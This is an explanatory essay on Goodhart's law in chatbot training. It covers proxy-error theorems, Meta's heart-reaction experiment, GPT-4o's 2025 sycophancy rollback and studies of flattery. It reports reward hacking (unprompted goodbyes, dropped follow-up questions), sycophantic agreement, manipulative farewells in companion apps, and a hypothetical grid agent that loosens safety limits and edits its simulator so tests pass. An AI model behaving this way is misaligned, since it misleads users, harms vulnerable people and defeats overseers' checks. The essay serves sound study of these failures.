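The noisy proxy loses half its apparent gain to regressional Goodhart, but harder selection never makes the answers worse. With the exploitable proxy, quality peaks at about 2.0 when the policy writes roughly 70 answers, and then collapses. The exploitable proxy gives better results than the noisy one at 10 or 100 answers, but much worse results at 1,000. Someone choosing between the two by testing them on random pairs would pick the exploitable proxy in all three cases.

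The exploit is easy to miss until answers are selected. Someone who reads 1,000 random answers has a 37% chance of seeing no exploit, whereas 63% of the winners from batches of 1,000 are exploits.

To interpret their curves, Gao and colleagues proved that if the only problem were independent normal error, the gold score would keep rising with the proxy score. It fell, so this error could not be the only problem. They attributed the fall mainly to the extremal Goodhart effect, in which optimisation leads to answers unlike any in the reward model's training. They linked this effect to β and ordinary noise to α.

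### How the tails of the error decide the outcome

The two proxies in the table differ in how common very large errors are compared with very high quality. The extreme end of a distribution is its *tail*. A normal distribution has a light tail, in which errors become much less likely with each step outwards. A power law has a heavy tail, in which doubling the size of an error divides its probability by a fixed number, so very large errors still occur.

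*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* analyses several cases, including the heavy-tailed errors for which it finds the negative correlation. El-Mhamdi and Hoang considered what happens when only the highest-scoring options are kept and the selection gets stricter. They call it *weak* Goodhart if stricter selection eventually becomes useless, and *strong* Goodhart if it becomes harmful. The table gives their main cases, in which the score is the goal plus an independent error.

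| True goal | Error | Effect of selecting harder |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | The goal keeps improving, but the score says less and less about differences among the top options |
| Spread evenly between 0 and 1 | Exponential | The goal improves, then stays level |
| Spread evenly between 0 and 1 | Power law | The goal improves, then falls back to its average without any selection |
| Power law | Power law with a sufficiently thinner tail | The score becomes an almost perfect guide |
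| Power law | Power law with a thicker tail | Among the top options, higher scores go with worse results |

A high correlation between score and goal gives little protection. When the goal is evenly spread and the error follows a power law, trouble can begin once the selected fraction is about as small as the ratio of the error's standard deviation to the goal's. By that rule, selecting less than the top 49% is unsafe at a correlation of 0.9, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. The rule isn't general. In one example where the goal also followed a power law, the harm began only at around the top 1 in 4 million.

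El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommendation system whose users grow attached to whatever they have already seen. The score underestimated this attachment but had a correlation of 0.8 with users' actual satisfaction. Out of 100,000 versions, the one with the highest score gave users a satisfaction of 986, while the best one gave them 56,539. The simulation is very simple, and they do not offer it as evidence about real systems.

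Assuming independent errors is convenient but often unrealistic. *When is Goodhart catastrophic* derives a similar result about tails. One of its reviewers objected that people worry about Goodhart's law because a proxy behaves differently in different circumstances, so its errors are not independent of the goal. The errors in the exploit example also depend on the goal, since only very bad answers receive the inflated score.

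When the error depends on the goal, the outcome can be much worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, but has its heaviest tail where the goal is worst. Selecting harder then makes the expected result worse without limit. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the independence assumption and again classified the effects by the tails of the goal and the error. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) applies the distinction between useless and harmful optimisation to general-purpose AI.

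A designer can learn from these theorems what to worry about, but they are hard to apply because the designer has to know the tail of the error distribution. Large errors are rare in ordinary data, so testing on such data reveals little about them.

### How much a safe proxy would have to contain

The worst the policies in these experiments could do was write bad answers. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers a system that can act in the world and knows how its environment works. The system chooses the plan with the highest expected proxy reward. Its objective is consequentialist, meaning that the reward depends only on the outcome and not on how the system brought it about.

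Marklund and colleagues define a catastrophe by comparing two robots. One has a random, untrained controller, so it falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The other is superintelligent but has a random goal, and it might rearrange the whole world to achieve it. The second robot is dangerous because it is competent, since a clumsy system can't do much damage whatever its goal. They set a safety threshold between these two levels of performance and call anything below it catastrophic.

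Their main theorem gives a minimum for the information about people's real preferences that a proxy must contain if a fully capable system is to stay above the threshold:

information ≥ D / p.

Here p is the chance that a capable system can bring about the single most attainable outcome, averaged over the environments it might be in. D measures how far the safety threshold is above what a random goal would achieve. In typical cases, D grows with the number of bits (yes-or-no answers) needed to identify one safe outcome. Dividing by p is necessary because any one safe outcome will probably be impossible to reach, so the proxy has to identify many alternatives.

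Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that runs the software for an energy grid. Its reward depends on having few outages and passing regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. This puts the grid at risk of a major blackout. The designers could correct this failure once they saw it, but there are too many possible failures to list in advance. Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes of data, and that a safe proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

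Those figures are guesses, and the theorem can give much smaller ones. If the threshold is 0.5 and a random goal achieves about 0.001, then

D = 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.001) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.999) ≈ 4 bits.

If p is one in a million, the minimum is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which a designer could easily supply, although it may not be enough. The minimum becomes prohibitive only if safe outcomes are astronomically rare or particular outcomes are far harder to reach.

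The theorem's most questionable assumption is that the values of different outcomes are independent, so a learner who finds out that one blackout is bad can infer nothing about the next. Yudkowsky's count of possible smile concepts similarly left out whatever allows a learner to generalise. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge the problem and extend the theorem to groups of outcomes that share the same value. They argue that the requirement stays just as large if the outcomes in each group are either all attainable or all unattainable. But they still assume that values in different groups are independent, and they leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to future work.

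The theorem also assumes that what people value is independent of what is attainable, and that the designer fixes the proxy before the system learns about its environment, so it doesn't cover a system that keeps asking people what they want. Marklund and colleagues note that a chatbot that has finished training isn't explicitly maximising an objective while people use it, so the theorem doesn't directly cover that case either.

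### When a crude proxy is enough

Marklund and colleagues also proved a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. However few bits a designer can communicate, some proxy within that limit, optimised with some level of pressure, does better on average than the best a system could do with no information. The system starts from a random choice among the plans that look best without information, and the proxy may shift that choice only slightly. The result requires that some of these plans sometimes turn out better than others, because otherwise shifting the choice could not help.

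The exploitable proxy is harmful when the policy writes 10,000 answers, but it raises the expected quality from about 0 to 1.5 when the policy writes 10. The drawing program that Jaques and colleagues trained on smiles also improved under light optimisation, with a much cruder proxy.

Goldilocks' Law guarantees that a suitable proxy and level of pressure exist, but it doesn't show how to find them or guarantee that a particular crude proxy will help. Gao and colleagues could locate the best stopping point because they had the gold score for every answer. A company that trains a chatbot on real people's reactions has to estimate that point from separate human judgements. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends collecting these judgements however high the reward model's score is.

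## Meta's chatbot trained to win heart reactions

Unlike Gao and colleagues, a company with a popular chatbot can judge replies by the reactions that some real users leave. Researchers at Meta did this in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). They trained versions of the company's general-purpose chatbot, Meta AI, to write replies that users would mark with a heart, then tested those versions on the public. Companies usually train chatbots on the judgements of annotators who follow written guidelines, but the researchers doubted that these annotators want the same things as ordinary users.

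### Choosing the heart

Users of Meta AI can hold a finger on a reply and select a heart, which they do for about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages. Han and colleagues admit that choosing a signal often begins with "vibes", but they wanted one that was clearly positive or negative, common enough to learn from and connected with long-term satisfaction.

To check whether reactions were connected with long-term satisfaction, they used *retention*, meaning that a person was still using Meta AI 8 to 14 days after first trying it. They compared people's first-day reactions with whether they stayed, allowing for differences such as how many prompts each person had sent. When the share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of staying were 8% higher. The same increase in the share of thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds, and the same increase in thumbs-down went with 7% lower odds.

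These effects are small. An 8% increase in the odds raises a 50% chance of staying to about 52%. If the share means hearts per message, 10 percentage points is also a hundred times the average rate. People who already like the chatbot may both give more hearts and stay longer. If so, getting more hearts from them would not make anyone stay.

Han and colleagues do not claim to optimise users' true satisfaction, and call hearts a practical proxy for it. Satisfaction is the target state and the heart is the indicator. The chatbot was trained on predicted hearts, so the proxy objective is one step further from satisfaction than actual hearts are.

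### Predicting hearts

The reward model was a small version of Meta's Llama 3 language model that learned to estimate the probability of a heart. It learned from 1 million examples, each containing up to ten turns of conversation, the user's latest message, the chatbot's reply and a label for whether the user gave a heart. 10% of the examples had received a heart, compared with about 0.1% at the natural rate.

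Gao's reward models compared two answers to the same prompt, but users give a heart to a single reply. They may have liked that reply or the whole conversation before it. Han and colleagues tested whether this mattered by splitting up the pairs in a public preference dataset, and accuracy fell by only about 3%. But the labels in that dataset came from comparing final replies, so they could not learn from this test what happens when people reward a conversation as a whole.

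The finished reward model predicted hearts well. Given two later messages, one with a heart and one without, it scored the one with the heart higher about 85% of the time. The researchers also took ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none trained to win hearts, and averaged the reward model's scores for each version's replies to 10,000 prompts. These averages had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in the rate of heart reactions that Meta had seen in live tests.

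Han and colleagues concluded that Meta could use the score, alongside other checks, to block the release of a chatbot that users would like less. They also found that the reward model was poor at telling factual replies from false ones and sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals. They expected it to be useful mainly for improving tone and style.

### Three versions in a live test

The researchers trained three versions of a larger Llama 3 model. All three gave a weight of 0.7 to a helpfulness score and 0.3 to a safety score, both from reward models trained on annotators' preferences. The weight on predicted hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The researchers used best-of-n sampling to pick the highest-scoring of four replies to each prompt, then trained the chatbot to write more like the chosen replies. A penalty limited how far it could move from the original model. They repeated this for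 roughly 10,000 steps, which optimised for the combined score much more strongly than picking the best of four once.

Meta then assigned users to the three versions at random, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | Heart weight 0 | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate with real users | about 0.1% | 9.7% higher | 28% higher |
| Average predicted chance of a heart | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
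| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 (down 4%) | 1.28 (down 16%) |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Follow-up questions | baseline | about half as many | about half as many |

Per million replies, the increases are roughly 97 and 280 extra hearts on top of about 1,000. The smaller increase is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7% to 19%. The true uncertainty is probably larger for both increases, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one person can send many.

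The replies became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, but hardly changed in length. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

### Where the goodbyes came from

People often give a heart as they finish a conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one, probably because users who had enjoyed the conversation gave a heart for it when the chatbot said goodbye. The reward model learned this correlation, and training then made the chatbot say goodbye more often, even when the user wasn't leaving.

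In one example from Han and colleagues, a user greets the chatbot, and it replies that it was nice chatting and wishes them a wonderful day. In another, a user types gibberish several times, and the version with the highest heart weight says goodbye every time. Dropping follow-up questions is less absurd but could matter more. When a user says they are having a bad day, the original chatbot asks what is on their mind. The higher-scoring reply leaves out that question and offers encouragement and a list of resources.

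This is causal Goodhart, because saying goodbye doesn't make the preceding conversation any better. The researchers call it *reward hacking*, which means raising a reward in a way its designers did not want. They saw repeated goodbyes only in the version with a heart weight of 0.3, although use of "bye" had already nearly tripled at a weight of 0.1.

The extra goodbyes can explain only a little of the increase in hearts. The share of replies containing "bye" rose by about 2 percentage points. Even if each of those replies was twice as likely as an average reply to win a heart, the heart rate would rise by only about 2%, not 28%. The count misses farewells such as "take care", but most of the increase probably came from the more cheerful tone. It is harder to judge whether that tone was an improvement than whether a chatbot should say goodbye to someone who has just said hello.

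### What the correlation of 0.95 had tested

The reward model still worked as a detector of hearts when the chatbot began to exploit it, which was a harder test than the one with the ten earlier chatbots. The average predicted chance of a heart rose by 18% and 33% in the two heart-trained versions, and the heart rate with real users rose by 9.7% and 28%. Both predictions are within the confidence intervals for the live results.

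The doubtful step was from hearts to satisfaction, which the correlation of 0.95 did not test. A chatbot that won hearts by ending conversations too early would have scored well on both predicted and actual hearts, and so would have fitted the correlation. The retention evidence did concern something beyond hearts, but it came from ordinary use, before any chatbot had been trained to win them. In this it resembles the 77% in the shop example, which was correct until the manager ordered the staff to smile.

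So the validation supported using the score to compare chatbots that had not been trained on it, but not maximising it. To support that, the researchers would have had to train a chatbot on predicted hearts and then judge it by something other than hearts, as Jaques and colleagues did when they asked people which sketches they preferred. *Echo-N1* (2025), a study of empathetic chatbots, also found that accuracy on held-out examples is often not enough to predict how a reward model will behave in training. One of the reward models it tested led to severe reward hacking.

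### What the live test left unmeasured

Han and colleagues report no direct measure of satisfaction, such as asking users whether a conversation had helped. They also give no retention figures for the three versions, although retention was their main reason for choosing hearts. Retention could have risen or fallen, since a chatbot that ends conversations early might annoy some people and suit others.

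The heart rate counts hearts per reply, so it can rise when conversations get shorter, even if users give no more hearts. Suppose that 1,000 conversations of ten replies each receive ten hearts in total, a rate of 0.1%. If the chatbot shortens the conversations to an average of 7.8 replies and still receives ten hearts, the rate becomes 10/7,800, or 0.128%, an increase of 28%. There is no evidence that conversations shortened by this much, but the paper doesn't report their length, and the chatbot had learned to end them.

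The helpfulness figures are also hard to interpret, because they are scores from a reward model and don't directly show whether users found the replies less helpful. Percentage changes in these scores mean little, because only the differences between scores matter. If the scores follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the drop from 1.53 to 1.28 means that an annotator would prefer a typical reply from the heart-trained version about 44% of the time, which is a real loss but perhaps a smaller one than "down 16%" suggests. For the version with a heart weight of 0.1, the figure is about 48%.

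The researchers also removed the numbers from the chart supporting the correlation of 0.95, so readers cannot see how much the ten chatbots differed. They describe the training as maintaining safety, which is slightly generous because violations rose by more than a percentage point in both heart-trained versions.

### Meta's character chatbots

A later Meta project was more cautious about user reactions. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model behind the AI characters that people can create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The goal was engagement, measured by how regularly people used the characters and how much they used them when they did. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement.

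The team tried predicting hearts, thumbs-up and whether the user would continue the conversation, but decided that these predictions were unsuitable as a direct reward in reinforcement learning. One reason was that users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common, which the team calls ending bias. Users also tended to skip the thumbs-up when the chatbot asked a clarifying question and give it to the final answer, so the predictor scored long answers higher than questions. Both findings are consistent with the goodbyes and missing questions in the heart experiment. The team used predicted thumbs-up and continuation only to help select training examples, and dropped predicted hearts.

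Nie and colleagues based their main reward on annotators' preferences, and it had problems too. Version 12 seemed to do very well on users' conversations, where the reward model scored its replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time. But on in-house conversations the figure was only 43.7%, and in the live test usage fell by 2.9%. They now treat a preference rate above 65% as a warning that training has gone too far. This warning is useful, but the threshold is based on a handful of releases with one clear failure. The live test would also fail to detect a chatbot that increased engagement at its users' expense, because engagement was what they were maximising.

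Reactions from users can also push a model towards asking more questions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a coding model that the software company Cursor updates as often as every five hours using people's responses. Part of the model's reward depended on the edits it made to users' code. It learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. The team noticed that the model was making fewer edits and changed the reward. They argue that reward hacking is harder when real users need working software. That seems right for code, but someone chatting for companionship has no comparable test of whether the chatbot has done its job.

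Users sometimes explain what was wrong with a reply, which is more informative than a heart. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports improvements from training on such comments and on users' longer conversation histories. The experiments used a fixed collection of conversations, so they did not test what happens when a chatbot can influence the next round of comments.

### Training for return visits

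Some developers aim at retention more directly. In 2023, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, trained a reward model on user interactions with companion chatbots from the company Chai Research and used it to reject low-scoring replies. In live tests, this lengthened conversations by up to 70% and raised retention by more than 30%. But Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, found that optimising for conversation length could make a chatbot more controversial or unfriendly, while optimising for positive reactions could make it less so.

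Companion apps also handle goodbyes very differently from the heart-trained chatbot. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined 1,200 farewells on popular apps, with a language model writing the user's side. The apps answered 37% of them with an emotionally manipulative message, such as a guilt trip or a hint about something the user would miss. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such messages increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. Curiosity and anger explained the effect rather than enjoyment, which shows that people can stay longer without liking it more. The study didn't examine how companies had trained the apps, so it doesn't show that training for retention caused the manipulation.

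Retention gains can also be partly illusory. *SAGE* (2026) describes eight rounds of adjusting the instructions given to Ash, Slingshot AI's mental-health chatbot, to bring more users back the next day. Multiplying the measured gains gives an improvement of 29.4%. According to the paper, this is too high because each round kept the candidate with the best result, which was partly luck. This selection effect is called regressional Goodhart. The product's own records showed a rise of 13.7% over the same period.

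In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) tried to improve Ash's retention without relying on one signal. They trained a model to predict 39 things about users' later behaviour, such as whether they would gain an insight, complain or return within a few days, and combined 26 of the predictions into one reward. They first tested different rewards on simulated users, using another model to predict whether each user would come back.

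Rewarding agreement alone achieved 95% of the combined reward's gain in predicted retention. But the simulated users wrote shorter messages. They also showed fewer signs of distress, which the researchers think was because they were revealing less, not because they felt better. Rewarding longer user messages led the simulated users to dwell on their problems. With one training method, predicted retention rose by 7 percentage points even though the chatbot's replies had become a repeated filler word. The retention predictor had passed validation. When its predictions and live experiments both showed a clear change, the direction matched 86% of the time.

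In a three-week test of the combined reward on real users, with about 6,700 people in each group, the share returning the next day rose by 2.15 percentage points and the share returning after a week rose by 2.60. Users also expressed more positive feelings, appreciation and insight. The simulations suggested that the single-signal versions could harm vulnerable people, so Zhu and colleagues did not test them on real users. The evidence that those versions fail therefore comes only from simulation.

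They could not measure changes in depression symptoms at this scale, and used return visits partly because the app records them automatically. They argue that people have to come back to benefit, and cite an association between using Ash more and improving more. But someone who has recovered may have no reason to open a mental-health app, and the retention figure counts that person the same as someone who gave up on the app.

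## GPT-4o's flattery and what users prefer

In April 2025 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, which it had trained partly on users' reactions, much as Meta had done with hearts. The new version flattered people so heavily that OpenAI began withdrawing it four days later. This behaviour is an example of *sycophancy*, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest.

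### How OpenAI trained and tested the update

OpenAI published two accounts of the episode. The shorter one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, came out within days and blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) followed on 2 May with more detail.

OpenAI first trains a model on examples of good answers, then uses reinforcement learning with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The weight on each signal affects how the model behaves. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used its memory of a user and gave it more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

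Changes that are harmless individually can do harm together. Suppose, for example, that a frank answer scores 2 points higher than a flattering one on the main signal but 2.5 points lower on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

| Weight on main signal | Weight on thumbs | Frank answer's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.4 − 0.75 = 0.65 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.2 − 1.0 = 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 − 1.25 = −0.25 |

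After moving a tenth of the weight, the frank answer still scores higher. Moving another tenth makes training favour flattery, although neither signal has changed. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and gives no results for a version without the thumbs signal, so it is unclear how much that signal contributed to GPT-4o's flattery.

Before the release, OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of test prompts, and the results generally looked good. None of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's published principles for its models discouraged it. The company then ran an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new version and comparing their reactions with those of users on the existing one. The users who got the new version seemed to like it, but some of the expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, thought it felt slightly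 off.

OpenAI had to choose between good A/B test results for its GPT-4o update and the doubts of a few expert testers. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was the wrong call. The A/B tests measure side-by-side preferences, usage, and the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that OpenAI had used in training. That overlap made the results weaker evidence than they seemed, while the expert testers based their judgments on something other than these measures.

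OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it had decided the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI also changed its release rules so that problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, can block a launch even when the A/B test looks good and the only evidence against the model is people's impressions. The company promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, let some users try models early and publish the known limitations of each update. In its shorter account, it also promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight in training and to let users choose between personalities.

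### What employees told reporters

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* article on the episode, draws on the newspaper's interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four employees said the update, known internally as HH, had stood out in the A/B tests because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily. OpenAI does not mention return rates in its accounts.

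The report also differs from OpenAI's account of the warnings. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees said that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had set up an internal messaging channel to discuss it. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal test result.

If the employees are right about return rates, "short-term feedback" doesn't fully explain the problem. Meta's researchers had used people's return after a week or more to justify training on hearts, and daily return also favoured HH. Frequent use is also an uncertain sign of benefit. An earlier study by OpenAI and MIT followed 981 people for a month and found that those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This may be partly because lonely or distressed people use it more.

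The rollback did not remove the problem entirely. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic, and the late March version was one of them. The *Times* found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. Individual cases can't show how often the chatbot was the cause, but these are serious enough that it should not be judged by its average rating alone.

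Trial users liked the model, yet many others complained about it within two days. The complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users, who may not have been typical. Flattery may also lose its appeal once people can compare the replies they get. When one user asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Anyone who saw that exchange had reason to doubt ChatGPT's praise for their own ideas.

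### Misled or pleased?

People might approve of a flattering answer because it has misled them or because they enjoy agreement. If it has misled them, they have misjudged the answer, and better-informed raters would do so less often. If they enjoy agreement, the rating accurately records what they like, and collecting more ratings will only confirm it.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. All five praised a piece of writing more when the user claimed to like it. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

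To find out whether people's ratings encouraged this, the researchers analysed 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared for Anthropic. A language model described how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs. A statistical model then estimated how each feature affected people's choices. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people preferred, though truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

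No feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, but training can exploit even a small preference every time it applies. If agreeing with the user raises that chance from 50% to 56%, then under the Bradley–Terry formula it adds ln(0.56/0.44) ≈ 0.24 points of reward each time the chatbot has an opportunity to agree.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether people could be misled. They collected 266 common misconceptions and generated persuasive answers agreeing with each, using a reward model to pick the best of 4,096 attempts. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored these answers above a brief correction 95% of the time. This may partly reflect a preference for any developed argument over a bare denial. The flattering answers usually scored lower than corrections that explained the error, but for the hardest misconceptions they still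 scored higher 45% of the time.

Human raters also usually preferred the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These raters did not hold the misconceptions themselves, and the researchers did not let them look anything up. Nobody was flattering them, so when they chose the false answer, it was most likely because it had convinced them.

Optimising for such judgements had mixed effects. Some kinds of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but using the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers reduced two kinds, including the tendency to adopt a user's wrong answer. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so these judgements could not be its only source.

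### Taking the user's side

Factual questions have a correct answer, but when someone asks whether they treated a friend badly, there may be nothing to look up, and the chatbot has only the user's account. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) examines how chatbots respond to such questions and how the answers affect people.

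The researchers tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and others from Anthropic, Google and Meta. One set of prompts was 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts where the community had judged the poster to be at fault, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average. Another set of prompts described harmful actions, such as lying about when a document was sent. Of the replies that took a clear position, 47% endorsed the action. Across the tests, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

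The comparison with people has limits. The community sided with none of the 2,000 posters because the researchers had selected the posts that way, although other baselines, such as the judgements of online workers, gave similar results. According to the preprint of the same title by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), the models had to answer the Reddit posts with a one-word verdict. Random verdicts would have favoured the posters about half the time. The result therefore shows that the models were poor at recognising when users were at fault, but not how they would have phrased their judgement in an ordinary conversation. The tests ran from March to August 2025 and used a version of GPT-4o from before the April update, so the update didn't create the problem.

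Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being at fault in a conflict taken from Reddit and read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or told them they were wrong. In the third, people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table gives the estimated effect of the approving version, in points on scales from 1 to 7.

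| | Imagined conflict, tone varied | Imagined conflict, "human" or "AI" label varied | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief that they were right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the answer | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants' willingness to make amends, measured by three statements about apologising, improving the situation and changing their own behaviour, fell by 28%, 21% and 10% in the three experiments. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had been told they were wrong apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval. People still trusted the approving version more, and many described it as objective or honest.

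The experiments had no neutral version. The researchers had tried neutral replies, but people often took these as approval. According to the preprint, the researchers instructed the comparison chatbot in the live chat to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". People who preferred an approving chatbot to that one might still prefer tactful honesty to flattery. The experiments also leave unclear how much approval discouraged people from apologising and how much condemnation encouraged them.

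The live chats also concerned ambiguous conflicts, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The case that approval did harm is stronger for the imagined conflicts, where other people had judged the person to be wrong. All three experiments measured effects immediately after a single exchange, and mostly measured what people intended to do.

### When sincere judgements disagree

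Suppose a man misses his sister's birthday dinner and asks a chatbot whether he was wrong. The chatbot tells him he was right to put himself first. He feels better and gives it a thumbs-up. A month later his sister has stopped calling, and he wishes somebody had told him to apologise. His sister, who never used the chatbot, thinks it gave him terrible advice.

All of these judgements are sincere. The employers who gave five stars to workers they would not rehire, by contrast, knew their ratings were too generous, so a confidential question could reveal their real opinion. The man really was satisfied straight after the conversation, so asking him confidentially then wouldn't help. The chatbot would have to ask him later, and even then it would miss his sister's opinion.

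Cheng and colleagues measured participants' immediate approval directly, but measured effects on other people only through what participants intended and wrote. They did not ask participants weeks later whether the advice had been good. Their results therefore show approval rising while willingness to make amends falls, but not that people came to regret the advice. OpenAI's plan to weight long-term satisfaction more heavily depends on that later judgement. It might be just as favourable to flattery, because if the man's sister never calls, he may conclude that the chatbot was right about her.

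### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

Many people did not want a less flattering chatbot. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less validating and more willing to question delusional beliefs. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that some users told OpenAI that GPT-5 was colder and that they had lost a friend. In October the head of ChatGPT warned employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and a linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. By then customers could choose a personality such as "candid" or "friendly". *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, February 2026) reported that some people were trying to recreate the old model themselves.

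These users have a reasonable argument. An adult who finds a warm chatbot comforting does not need a company to decide that the comfort is a mistake, and someone who has just lost a parent may not want a critical assessment of how they are coping. Their preference had also lasted for months, so it was not just a momentary reaction. But a preference can last because a person still endorses it on reflection or because they have become dependent, and they might want the model back in either case.

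Choosing a friendly tone is different from choosing to be told that one is right. In one of the imagined-conflict experiments, Cheng and colleagues varied the tone and the verdict separately. A warmer tone did not significantly affect whether people thought they were right or how willing they were to make amends, but the verdict had a large effect on both. A chatbot could in principle be kind and still tell the man to apologise to his sister. Training one to do this may be harder. *SPINE* (2026), a test of sycophancy over long conversations, cites a study that, according to its title, found that training models to be warm made them more sycophantic.

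The argument for letting users choose is also weaker when their choice harms someone else. People can decide for themselves how much comfort they want, but the sister had no say in which personality her brother picked.

### Measuring and reducing sycophancy in 2026

According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, a team of Stanford psychiatrists and the children's media organisation Common Sense Media found in October 2025 that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at recognising mental health problems, but still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. The comparison was about safety in a crisis, which is only one part of sycophancy.

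Tests from 2023 have become too easy for newer models. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) used probes like those of Sharma and colleagues on models including Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 22 of its 24 results were 0%. The paper attributes the zeros to the test having reached its limit. The other two results were 3.3% and 6.7%, which would be one and two answers out of 30. If every result came from 30 answers, a model with a true rate of 5% would still score zero about one time in five.

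Newer tests focus on advice and longer arguments. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) used three tests on three small open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. A *base model* has only learned to predict text. *Supervised fine-tuning* then trains it on example answers, and preference training teaches it to favour the kind of answer that was preferred in comparisons. The table gives the average sycophancy rate across the three models.

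| | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer when the user objects | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Agrees with the user's stated opinion (50% is neutral) | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Flatters or spares the user in personal advice | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The biggest rise in flattering advice came before preference training, from the example answers. Yang and colleagues conclude that sycophancy owes less to people's preferences than most researchers have claimed, and more to developers' choice of training data.

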